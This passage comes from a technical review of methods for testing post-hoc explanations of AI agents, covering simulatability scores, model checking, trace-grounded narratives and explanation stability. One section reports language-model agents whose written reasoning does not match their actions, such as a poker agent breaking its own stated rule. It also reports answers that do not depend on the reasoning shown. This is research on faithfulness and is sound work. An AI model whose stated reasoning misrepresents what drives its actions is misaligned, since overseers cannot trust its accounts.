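| The same, after testing the claims in its draft | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model without tools wrote almost perfect prose, but only about one in seven of the predictions drawn from that prose were correct. Giving the model SHAP and the other tools barely helped.

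Adding a checking step did help. The explainer splits its draft into separate claims and marks those that rest only on noisy tools or its own general knowledge. It then designs up to three tests for each marked claim, either editing the state or searching for a counterfactual that can be confirmed by running the policy. Suppose one claim is that the agent made a stone pickaxe because of its interest in iron. The explainer can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the action stays the same, the claim fails, and the explainer drops or rewrites it. If the tests are inconclusive, the explainer leaves the claim out or words it as uncertain. The checked version takes about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the unchecked version.

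The reflection row in the table is there to rule out a simpler explanation, that any second draft is better than a first. Kim and colleagues took the same drafts and asked the model to consider what to keep, revise or remove, without running any tests. When they scored all the versions together, reflection left the average at 0.18, the same as the untouched drafts, while the tested explanations scored 0.40 and beat the reflected ones in 34 of the 41 scenarios. (The tested explanations had scored 0.46 in the main evaluation. The evaluator writes new predictions each time, so the score itself varies between reruns.)

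### How far to trust the improvement

One reason for caution is that the explainer checks its claims with the same kind of test later used to score them, which involves editing a state and running the policy. After checking, an explanation may contain a line such as "with no wood in its inventory, the agent still moves left". If the evaluator turns that line into a prediction, the prediction is almost certain to be right, but its success is weak evidence of how well a reader could predict the agent's action in a state the explainer had not tried.

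Kim and colleagues guarded against this in a second set of experiments, on tables of data, by giving only 0.3 of the credit to predictions that copy an edit from the explanation. They describe no such discount for the Crafter scoring. Access to the editing tool can't account for the whole gain, because the unchecked version could use it too and still scored 0.17. But the checked version made more queries to the policy, and no control made as many queries without aiming them at particular claims. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also acknowledge that no people took part, so nobody yet knows whether the checked explanations help people predict the agents.

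A second problem is that the tests for each explanation come from its own claims, so an explainer that makes a few narrow, safe claims gets easy tests, just as the low-battery sentence gets full marks from a tester who changes only the battery. To address this, the paper reports an informativeness rating alongside the faithfulness score. Checked and unchecked explanations both averaged 0.90 for informativeness, which is evidence against the idea that checked explanations score higher on faithfulness because they say less. But the rating came from a language model told to judge how confident a reader would feel about predicting the agent, whether or not the predictions would be right. Testing every explainer on the same fixed set of states would give better evidence, and Kim and colleagues suggest this as a complement.

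The experiments on tables of data showed that general knowledge can be enough to score well on simulation tests, which is another weakness of these tests. The classifiers being explained predicted diabetes, credit risk and reoffending. The task was to predict whether a change to a case would raise or lower the classifier's output, so guessing scores about 0.5. The plain language model scored 0.74 without querying the classifiers, and the explainer that tested its claims scored 0.70. It is well known, for example, that high glucose goes with diabetes, and a decent classifier has learned the same thing.

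To separate the two, Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset and retrained the classifiers. The plain model's average fell to 0.68 according to the paper's text, or 0.60 according to its table, while the explainer that tested its claims stayed at 0.71. A simulation score therefore needs to be compared with how well the predictor does without the explanation.

### Measuring the gain over a guess

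Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, build that baseline into the score. They study language models that explain their own answers. A model reads, say, a patient's details, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A second model, the predictor, then has to predict the first model's answer for another patient who differs in at most two features. It predicts once knowing only the first answer and once with the explanation as well. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the Normalized Simulatability Gain is

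$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

The denominator is the room left for improvement. If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 33%. A negative value means the explanations made the predictions worse.

The second case is always a real entry from the same dataset. This deals with two of the difficulties above, because the explanation doesn't influence which cases are used to test it and the tester doesn't create impossible patients. It also matters that the two cases are similar. Mayne and colleagues borrow an example from earlier work in which a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea, and the follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the answer requires knowing what weight the model would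 assign to a dollar bill, which no explanation of the first answer would include.

They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Five models, some of them among the 18, served as predictors. Explanations from every model helped, raising the predictors' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. Inconsistent answers account for the smaller part of the shortfall from 100%, since nobody can fully predict a model that answers the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would reach an NSG of 78%, while predictors given the explanations reached 36%.

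A sensible-sounding explanation might help a predictor even if it revealed nothing about the particular model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the models' own explanations had an NSG of 30% to 36%, and the replacements had 28% to 33%. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may well be right, but it seems at least as important that roughly nine tenths of the benefit was available from a model with access to only the question and the answer. A high NSG therefore mostly shows that the explanation describes the task in a way that many models share.

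Some bad failures also don't show up in the averages. In about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were exchanged, it swerved. Moral dilemmas like this had the lowest NSG of the seven datasets, 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes. However, there was little sign that explanations generally concealed prejudice. When the task was to predict someone's income, changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in race, sex or age did not.

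These were single yes-or-no answers, not agent runs. The predictors were also language models, which may be poor stand-ins for people. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested both models and people on general-knowledge questions with small variations, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car and then whether it could outrun a sports car. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Among 28 human volunteers, who read explanations by GPT-4, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. This difference of about 14 correct predictions out of 700 could be due to chance.

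The volunteers' confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Their written comments suggest why accuracy improved less. An explanation helped when it contained a criterion that also applied to the new question. But people sometimes relied on a vivid detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer, and switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one. On these yes-or-no questions, the judge model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, so the gains that Kim and colleagues and Mayne and colleagues measured with language models may not hold for human readers.

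### Exact answers about the environment

Some claims in an explanation are more about the agent's surroundings than about the agent. For example, "It went left because the right-hand path is a dead end" can be wrong about the path. If the environment is small enough, a program can check such claims exactly using probabilistic model checking. The program needs a description of every state, every action, and the probability of each result. In a slippery grid, for instance, the action "right" might reach the intended square with probability 0.8 and otherwise drift to one side. From this description, the program computes *V*(*x*), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from state *x*, and *Q*(*x*, *a*), the same probability if the agent first takes action *a*. These are the same as the expected rewards *V* and *Q* used earlier if reaching the goal earns 1 point and everything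 else earns nothing.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, used such calculations to mark language models' answers in seven environments. These included a slippery grid with holes, the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, a stock-trading task and a reservoir with uncertain inflow. The questions are the sort of thing an explanation would take for granted:

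- Which action is best here, and which is worst? The answers are the actions with the highest and lowest *Q*.
- Does this group of states contain a dead end, meaning a state where *V* is 0?
- Which of these two states is safer? Here the program compares the lowest achievable probability of ending up somewhere unsafe.
- Must every successful run pass through this state? The program blocks the state and checks whether the goal is still reachable.

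The models had to reply in a fixed format, so nobody had to extract claims from prose. Gross and Spieker also picked hard cases, such as two states with nearly equal chances of success. On these, the reasoning model Qwen3.5 passed 85% of tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, random answers passed 51%, and the small Gemma 3 1B passed 43%. On randomly chosen states, Gemma 3 1B passed 55% and random answers passed 54%.

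Scores varied widely between environments. Qwen3.5 averaged 0.99 on the river-crossing puzzle, a well-known problem whose solution was probably in its training data, but only 0.59 on a factory-scheduling task, where random answers scored 0.53. Dead ends were the hardest to identify, followed by the worst action in a state. These weaknesses matter in an explainer because people often want an explanation when something has gone wrong.

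The ranking of the two larger models looks reliable, but the small model's ranking below random guessing does not. In four of the seven environments, every score on the two questions that compare the promise or safety of two states is exactly 0 or 1, even for random answers. Each of these scores seems to come from a single test case, yet it counts as much in the average as a score based on twenty cases.

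These questions all concern the best possible behaviour in the environment, which may be quite different from what a particular trained agent does. Suppose the warehouse robot's best action with a low battery and a parcel on board is to recharge first, because it might otherwise stop in an aisle. If an explainer with perfect knowledge of the warehouse assumed that the robot had learned this too, it would wrongly predict that the robot would dock, when in fact the robot drives on.

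Gross and Spieker therefore call a pass a necessary condition for faithfulness, but don't treat it as sufficient. A pass isn't necessary for every explanation, though. The statement "the robot docks when its battery is low, it has no parcel and the path is clear" is completely faithful, and someone could write it without knowing what happens when a battery runs out. Knowledge of the environment becomes necessary when an explanation appeals to consequences, as in "it docked because it would otherwise have got stuck". Most explanations that people find satisfying do this.

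The same method could test knowledge of a particular agent. A fixed policy determines the agent's action in every state, so the program can compute how likely the agent is to reach the goal or come to harm. Gross and Spieker point this out but did not include such questions in their experiments. The larger restriction is that few real environments come with a complete description. Gross and Spieker hope that results in small worlds indicate how far to trust the same language models elsewhere, but the gap between 0.99 and 0.59 for one model makes that inference risky.

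### Comparing an explanation with the execution record

When a language-model agent searches the web and runs code, nobody has a complete description of its environment. People usually have the execution record, which can be very long. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn such records into a structured report and then into a short narrative. They used 548 records of three kinds of agent answering questions from the GAIA and HotpotQA benchmarks.

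Suppose the question is which of two films came out first. The method splits the goal into requirements, here the release year of each film. At every step, it notes three things about each requirement:

- whether the agent acts as though it has settled the matter, judging by its next action;
- whether the agent's own notes or tool inputs contain the answer;
- whether something a tool returned contains the answer.

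If the agent looks up only the first film and then answers, it has treated the second year as settled with no evidence in the record, and the report labels that requirement "ungrounded". If a search has already returned the second year but the agent keeps looking for it, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model proposes the entries, each with a pointer to the line of the log that supports it. Fixed rules then remove entries with invalid pointers and assign the labels. In a final call, the language model writes the narrative from the report alone, so each statement stays linked to its evidence.

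For 32 of the records, a human annotator filled in the same form directly from the log. The method's reports matched 81.6% of the annotators' entries on average. Reports that the same language model wrote in a single pass, using the same form, matched 6.1%, and 74% of those reports matched no entries.

Part of that gap comes from the form and how it is marked. An entry counts as correct only if all six of its items are correct: the agent's apparent commitment, both kinds of evidence, the supporting pointer, the change since the previous step and the final label. If those items were independent, a report with 63% of its items right would get only about 6% of entries right, and one with 97% right would get about 83%. The real errors are surely not independent, but the calculation shows how a strict rule magnifies a difference. The last two items also follow mechanically from the others. The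 method computes them by rule, while the single-pass model has to write them out and can make mistakes. The annotators also used categories that Vineis and colleagues had designed and built their method around, and the paper doesn't report whether two annotators would fill in the form the same way.

Human raters found that 87% of the narratives written from the single-pass reports, which matched at 0.061, were at least partly faithful to the record. For the full method, the figure was 100%. When the language model summarised the log directly, without a report, the raters rejected 12 of 26 narratives as unfaithful. Using a structured report therefore seems to help, though by much less than the gap between 0.816 and 0.061 suggests. The model also failed to produce direct summaries for 18% of the records, even after 20 attempts, partly because some logs were too long for it to take in. The same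 lightweight Gemini model wrote all the narratives, and a stronger one might benefit less from a report.

Vineis and colleagues also used a different language model to rate the narratives and compared its ratings with people's. The model's overall ratings were far too high. Among the direct summaries that both rated, people approved of 22% and the model approved of 83%. Across all the narratives, the model flagged only 11 of the 33 that people rated poor overall and 9 of the 25 that people found incomplete.

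The judge model did better on faithfulness when it could compare each narrative with the method's structured report, flagging 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful to the record. But it also flagged about 20 that people had accepted, most of them based on the single-pass reports. A judge model's approval means little without this kind of reference. A model that has one could be useful for picking out narratives to check, as long as a person then checks them.

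Even a perfect match with the record doesn't show what caused the agent's actions. Suppose the agent looks up both films, finds both years and gives the correct answer. "It answered after reading both pages" is then true. But the language model may have learned the dates in training and would then have given the same answer whatever the pages contained. The record would look the same either way. Vineis and colleagues say that their method can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the log, and they infer what the agent treated as settled from what it did next. To find out whether the pages affected the answer, a tester would have to alter one of them and run the agent again.

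### Reasoning that the agent writes itself

Many language-model agents write out reasoning before they act, and people tend to read it as an explanation. It isn't strictly post-hoc, but it needs the same kind of checking, and the check itself can go wrong. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the move each one settled on in its reasoning with the move it made. A program that searched the text for phrases such as "should raise" found a mismatch in 26% of decisions by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22% by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When the program read the decision from a labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The phrase search had often picked up a move that the agent mentioned only in passing. The low figures are still weak evidence that the agents follow their reasoning, since the labelled line comes just before the move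 and the agent only has to repeat itself.

More errors occurred between the reasoning and the decision. In a separate run, the agents wrote down their estimated chance of winning, the pot odds (the price of staying in, as a share of the pot after paying it) and a rule from their instructions for comparing the two. In one case, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. The rule was to raise if its chance exceeded the pot odds by more than 0.05, but Haiku only called, citing the hand's "marginal strength". It broke the rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and in 217 of those it played more cautiously than the rule required. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke the rule in only about 3% of its decisions. Wang treats these cases as a gap in faithfulness. But when Haiku says it did not raise because its hand was weak, that may be the true reason, and the rule it wrote down may have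 had no effect.

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests whether altering an agent's reasoning changes its answer. The method replaces the first step of the reasoning with its opposite, lets the agent continue from there, and has another language model compare the new answer with the old one. With an agent based on GPT-4o, the answer stayed essentially the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematical ones. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the agent's answer largely doesn't depend on its written reasoning.

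The numbers are doubtful because the paper describes a set of 500 questions but discusses an audit of 30 pieces of reasoning. The conclusion is also too strong. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the planted contradiction in a later step and went back to its original view. In those runs, the later reasoning may be what preserved the answer. A run is suspicious if the agent accepts the false premise, reasons from it and still reaches the old answer, but the published rates don't separate these runs from the ones where the agent noticed the contradiction.

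## Stability: does the same agent get the same explanation twice?

When two explanations of an agent's decision differ, the explainer is not always at fault. The agent may have been in a slightly different state, or it may have been retrained. The explainer may also have used a new sample of data or different random numbers.

A new data sample or a new set of random numbers doesn't change the agent or its decision, so any difference in the explanation counts against the explainer. If the warehouse robot docks "because its battery was low" according to one sample of site A's steps, and "because it had no parcel" according to another, the difference comes from the sampling. When the state changes slightly, a different explanation counts against the explainer only if the agent treats both states alike.

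A change in the explanation after retraining usually doesn't count against the explainer, because retraining can produce a different agent. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot policies trained with different random seeds to put a peg into a hole could behave quite differently, and some learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. An explainer that gave all of these policies the same explanation would be wrong about some of them. Several evaluation frameworks expect similar explanations for models trained on the same data, but Dembinsky and colleagues left this out of their definition because two models can reach the same prediction by different reasoning. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) presents a fast approximation of Shapley values designed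 to follow an agent as its behaviour changes.

Anyone who needs explanations to still hold after retraining therefore has to start with the training method. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a suitably strict standard, under which two training runs that share the same internal random numbers but draw fresh experience should, with high probability, produce identical policies and not just similar rewards.

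### Small changes to the state

The usual measure for slightly altered states is Relative Input Stability, which Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. Let *e*<sub>x</sub> be the list of attribution scores in state *x*, and let *x*′ range over nearby states in which the model makes the same prediction. Then

$$\text{RIS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\lVert \dfrac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x} \right\rVert_p}{\max\left(\left\lVert \dfrac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert_p,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

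The numerator is the proportional change in the scores and the denominator is the proportional change in the state, both calculated feature by feature. The bars combine each set of changes into a single number, and the small constant ε<sub>min</sub> prevents division by zero. With only one feature, a score that changes by 10% when the feature changes by 2% gives a value of 5. Higher values mean less stability.

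The formula counts a score's rise from 0.001 to 0.002 as much as a rise from 0.4 to 0.8, although nobody would care about the first change. It also gives a perfect 0 to an explainer that returns the same scores in every state. And if the tester uses the same background data throughout, the measure can't detect that the scores depend on that data.

Without the condition that the prediction stays the same, the measure would penalise an explainer for changing its explanation when the warehouse robot stopped docking. But the condition also prevents the measure from assessing the docking decision, because flipping any one fact in a docking state changes the robot's action and leaves no neighbouring state to compare. Xiong, Hu and colleagues print the formula without this condition in *XRL-Bench*, a benchmark of explainers for reinforcement-learning agents.

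Even with the condition, the measure can penalise a correct explanation. The robot drives forward when its path is clear, its battery is full and it has no parcel. It also drives forward when its path is clear, its battery is low and it is carrying a parcel. The full battery keeps it from docking in the first state, and the parcel does in the second, so a good explanation should differ between the two even though the action is the same.

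Agarwal and colleagues raise the same objection about neural networks, which can reach the same prediction by activating different neurons. They propose two variants. Instead of dividing by the change in the input, Relative Representation Stability divides by the change in a hidden layer, and Relative Output Stability divides by the change in the output scores from which the network picks its prediction. Both allow the explanation to change more where the network's behaviour changes more. The output variant would not help with the robot, whose output is identical in the two driving states, and the hidden-layer variant requires access to the network's internals.

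The study compared seven attribution methods, including a random control, on credit, bail and income data. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over many noisy copies of the input, did best on the two new variants.

For agents, Xiong and colleagues computed Relative Input Stability for seven explainers in six games. Four of the explainers show how much the ranking depends on the game:

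| Explainer | Basketball game | Lunar Lander | Cart Pole | Flappy Bird | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSHAP | 1.26 | 2.62 | 21.10 | 7.36 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.47 | 2.80 | 13.71 | 10.34 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
| GradientSHAP | 1.42 | 3.13 | 18.52 | 10.73 | 0.66 | 5.49 |
| SARFA | 1.07 | 6.41 | 54.19 | 10.42 | 0.65 | 2.29 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that DeepSHAP gives the most stable explanations, but it had the lowest value of all the explainers in only three of the six games. SARFA, which alters features and measures the effect on the chosen action, came second in the basketball game and second to last in Cart Pole. The values can't be compared across games because they depend on the features and their scales.

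### An agent whose own decision flips nearby

A tester needs to know where the agent's action changes to tell an unstable explainer from a sensitive agent. Elashkin and Grumberg's STACHE returns a region in which the action stays the same. Its search is exact and uses no random numbers, so the same policy and state always give the same region.

One of their test cases is a taxi that must collect a passenger on a small grid. When a fully trained agent picks up the passenger, the region contains only three states, which differ only in the passenger's destination. If the taxi or the passenger is somewhere else, the agent correctly drives instead. In a state where the trained agent drives south towards the passenger, the region contains 125 states. A half-trained agent drives north from that same state, and its region contains only that state, so each of the smallest possible changes to the state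 alters its action.

A small region isn't necessarily a fault. Picking up a passenger is right in only a few situations, while a sensible direction of travel should hold across many. But the tester can use the region's size to judge how stable an explanation should be. If a small change to the state takes the agent out of the region, the explanation ought to change with the action. The explainer may be at fault if its explanation changes a great deal inside the region.

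An explanation that changes within this region is only suspect, because both of the robot's reasons for driving forward occur there. The region has three states, all with a clear path: a full battery and no parcel, a full battery and a parcel, and a low battery and a parcel. A tester can check the explanation by changing one fact at a time in each state being compared and seeing whether the robot still drives forward. With a full battery and no parcel, only the battery and the path matter, while with a low battery and a parcel, only the parcel and the path matter. An explanation that changes from "full battery" to "parcel on board" between those two states therefore describes the robot correctly.

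This check requires states made of discrete, meaningful features, and the search takes longer as the region grows. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a version that stops at the nearest change of action, but it doesn't show the full extent of the region.

### Redrawing the data

The warehouse robot shows how much a new sample can matter to a surrogate. Suppose two engineers each draw 50 independent states at site A, record the robot's action in each and fit a surrogate. The robot docks in 2% of steps, so the chance that a sample contains no docking state is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. Assume that the learner finds the docking rule whenever it sees at least one case, and gets everything else right. The probability that the two surrogates agree on whether the rule exists is then

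$$0.64^2 + 0.36^2 \approx 0.54$$

That is barely better than a coin toss. Yet the surrogates choose the same action in at least 98% of steps, because they can differ only in docking states. The method is therefore very stable when judged by the surrogates' actions (prediction stability) but very unstable when judged by their rules (structural stability). Structural stability matters more to someone who reads a surrogate as an explanation, because that person reads the rules.

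Comparing trees by structure can also exaggerate their differences. After checking for obstacles, a tree can test the battery and then the parcel, or the parcel and then the battery. Both trees reproduce the robot's behavior perfectly, but a reader who assumes the earlier test is more important will still get a different account of the robot from each.

With larger samples of 200 states each, the two surrogates agree about the docking rule 97% of the time. But agreement doesn't rise steadily with sample size. With only ten states, the surrogates agree about 70% of the time, more often than with 50, because both usually miss the rule. At site B, where the robot docks in 20% of steps, a sample of 50 includes no docking steps only about once in 70,000 draws.

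This also makes it unreliable to estimate stability by resampling the data already in hand, which is a common shortcut. If the original 50 states include no docking state, no resample will include one, and every refitted surrogate will omit the rule. In 36% of cases, the surrogate would therefore appear perfectly stable despite missing the robot's rarest action. An engineer with a simulator or a long log can instead draw fresh states, or sample states according to what is at stake in them, as VIPER does. With the stakes assumed earlier for the robot, docking states would make up about half of such a sample, provided the log contains any. Real steps are also not independent. If docking steps tend to come in clusters, 50 steps from one run have more than a 36% chance of including none.

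### Different trees from the same agent

The best-known evidence against imitation trees comes from Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*. They recorded 10,000 episodes of a hand-written controller in each of two tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. They then fitted trees to the same recordings several times with the same settings, so any difference between the trees came from randomness in the fitting.

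Their trees are "soft". Each question is a weighted sum of all the features, and the answer is a probability of going left or right. Ding and colleagues' own design, the cascading tree, first combines the features into a few new ones and then bases its decisions on those. To compare two trees *L* and *X*, they match each question's list of weights with the closest list in the other tree and average the distances. In slightly tidied notation,

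$$D(L,X)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{m}\lVert l_m-x_n\rVert_1+\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\min_{n}\lVert l_m-x_n\rVert_1$$

where the *l*<sub>m</sub> are the *M* lists of weights in one tree and the *x*<sub>n</sub> are the *N* lists in the other. (The paper describes *M* and *N* as numbers of trees, but the formula is easier to make sense of if they count questions.) A distance of 0 means identical weights.

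| Tree and task | Distance to another fit | Distance to a random tree | Distance to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, pole balancing | 0.21 | 0.90 | not measured |
| Small cascading tree, pole balancing | 0.07 | 1.05 | not measured |
| Larger cascading tree, pole balancing | 0.19 | 1.03 | not measured |
| Soft tree, spacecraft | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Small cascading tree, spacecraft | 0.63 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
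| Larger cascading tree, spacecraft | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In the spacecraft task, two trees fitted to the same data were more than half as far apart as a fitted tree and a random one. The last column shows that the fitted trees' weights were about as far from the controller's as from a random tree's, even though trees of these sizes picked the controller's action in roughly 85% to 90% of states. Either the trees imitated the controller by quite different means, or the distance is a poor measure of how a tree behaves. The distance probably exaggerates the instability somewhat, as comparing the order of questions would for the robot.

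The differences in feature importance are harder to dismiss. Ding and colleagues fitted three soft trees with the same settings, and each matched the controller in 96% to 98% of test states. They then used three methods to compute how much each feature mattered at every step of one recorded landing. With every method, the importances differed considerably between trees, though this comparison rests on plots rather than a numerical measure.

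They concluded that fitting trees to an agent is not a suitable way to interpret it. Two small tasks and one family of trees can't justify so broad a conclusion, especially since the agent was a hand-written controller and not a neural network. No one seems to have directly replicated the result with a trained agent. But given this result, anyone who presents a single fitted tree as the explanation of an agent should show that a second fit has the same rules.

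The problem also affects methods that use a surrogate as an intermediate step. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* fits a decision tree to the agent and has a language model write the explanation from it. If the tree lacks the docking rule, the explanation will probably lack it too, however consistently the language model writes. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, fits a large collection of trees to the agent and computes Shapley values for them. Its stability score covers small changes to the state, so it would not show whether fitting the trees again gives different values.

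### How much background data SHAP needs

Attribution methods can be more stable than surrogates when the sample changes, because they query the policy directly. Suppose the background data from site A contain no low-battery states, while obstacles and parcels appear at their usual rates. To explain a docking decision, the explainer can still query the policy with the current state's low battery, so the Shapley scores barely change. They are about 0.68 for the battery, 0.23 for the missing parcel and 0.08 for the clear path, compared with the correct 0.65, 0.24 and 0.09. A surrogate fitted to the same recorded states would have no docking rule.

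Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on agents with continuous actions. They used KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by switching random sets of features on and off and fitting a weighted linear model to the policy's responses. The six tasks were landing a spacecraft and moving five kinds of simulated robot, and had 8 to 27 features. For each task, they reduced background data from ten episodes to between 1 and 100 points. They then compared the resulting scores for 1,000 states with those from a 1,000-point background, and repeated everything five times.

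When they picked the background points at random, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of points, as is usual for an average over independent samples, so four times as many points halved the error. Picking the centres of clusters instead gave smaller errors. In the Hopper task, where a one-legged robot has to move without falling over, the error at 100 points, estimated from their fitted curves, was about 5% of the action's standard deviation with random picks and 1.4% with clusters. Clustering took seconds or at most minutes, while computing the scores could take hours.

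They judged five points to be enough. Their standard was lenient, because the error only had to be well below the normal spread of the scores, and an error of that size could still swap the order of two features of similar importance. The experiment also measures how well a small sample stands in for a larger one from the same few episodes, so it does not cover background data from different conditions, such as using site B's data in place of site A's.

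Stable scores did not always identify the features that mattered for the agent's success. Engelhardt and colleagues ranked features by the average size of their scores, then hid one feature at a time from the agent by replacing it with its average value, and recorded the return over 100 episodes. In five tasks, hiding a higher-ranked feature tended to reduce the return more, with correlations between −0.53 and −0.91. In Hopper, the correlation was −0.04, and hiding almost any feature made the agent fail, whatever its score. In the other tasks, the largest mismatches between score and lost return also occurred when the robot fell over or reached a state that ended the episode. The scores measure a feature's effect on the agent's actions, and a feature with a small effect can still be needed to keep the robot upright.

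They also warn against reading too much into sudden changes over time. In one run of a swimming robot, the score for the sideways speed of its tip swung from strongly positive to strongly negative within about 15 steps. The score changed because one of the robot's joints had reversed its movement, even though the feature was no more or less important than before. This can happen because the scores have to add up to the difference between the action and its average.

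### Running the explainer again

With the agent, state and data all fixed, an explainer that uses random numbers can still give different results. The simplest measure is to run it *R* times and average the agreement between every pair of runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) does this for LIME:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{a<b}\rho\bigl(e^{(a)},e^{(b)}\bigr)$$

Here *e*<sup>(a)</sup> is the list of scores from run *a*, and ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if two runs put the features in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders.

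An average over all the features can hide how stable the top-ranked ones are, and those are normally the ones a reader uses. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) test how far down the ranking the order is reliable. They run the explainer 50 times and look at the spread of each feature's scores. If the spreads of two features overlap heavily, their order is unreliable. An explanation is *k*-stable if the top *k* features are clearly separated.

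On four tabular datasets, SHAP was usually more stable than LIME. With random-forest classifiers, SHAP's reliable ranking was at least as long as LIME's for every case in two datasets, and for 96% and 74% of cases in the other two. DiCE, a counterfactual method, sometimes did little better than random scores. None of these models was an agent, so the ranking of methods may not hold for agents.

A reliable ranking can also be short because the true importances are close, not because the explainer is flawed. The two smoke sensors from the earlier example have equal true scores, so random error determines which one ranks first, and it is more sensible to report a tie. Using artificial data, Conti and colleagues confirmed that the reliable ranking got shorter as the true importances got closer.

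Users can also often reduce or remove random error with more computation. The warehouse robot has only three features and eight subsets of them, so an explainer can compute its Shapley values exactly. For larger agents, more samples make reruns agree more closely, but they don't remove the scores' dependence on the background data.

### Accounts written by language models

When a language model writes the explanations, variation in the explanations is easy to confuse with variation in the agent. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gave agents the same tasks ten times and found between 1.6 and 3.3 different sequences of tool calls on average, although the tools always returned the same results. Two runs of the same task may therefore need different explanations. Testing the explainer requires saving the record of a single run and asking for several explanations of it.

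Few published studies measure whether the same agent gets the same explanation twice, but studies of related tasks suggest that, as with the robot's surrogates, explanations can vary while predictions stay stable. In *CLEV* (2025), a GPT model judged 100 answers to questions five times each. Its verdicts were the same every time, but its reasons often cited different facts.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured how consistently language models explain their decisions. The models either matched a client with a financial adviser or rated how risky a prompt was, and named the three factors that had most influenced the decision. The researchers then asked again with the same input and counted how many of the three positions had changed.

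| Task | Factors named freely | Factors chosen from a fixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 93% changed | 24% changed |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 86% changed | 24% changed |

Most of the change in the free answers may be in wording, since "savings" and "money to invest" would count as different. The fixed list removes that problem, but about a quarter of the positions still changed. Some of these changes may be small, because two factors that swap places count as two changes.

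A fixed list makes the answers more repeatable but doesn't make them right. In 58% of the adviser recommendations, changing some factor the model had not named altered its choice more often than changing one it had named. Pawar and colleagues therefore treat the fixed list as a way to get testable answers, not as evidence that the answers are faithful.

Much of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. Some variation remains even at temperature 0. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the rate at which verdicts flipped between identical trials from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9%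 for GPT-4.1-mini. The likely causes are tiny rounding differences and the way providers process requests in batches, which users can't control.

Longer answers leave more room for change than verdicts do. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) had a model list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice, at temperature 0 and with a fixed random seed. The two runs matched with an F1 score of 78%, where 100% would mean that both found the same issues. The model matched human experts about as closely as it matched itself. Answers to "why" questions seem to be especially unstable. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) had a model answer 44 questions about a paper eight times. Its answers varied more on questions that called for an assessment or a reason than on questions about what data the paper used.

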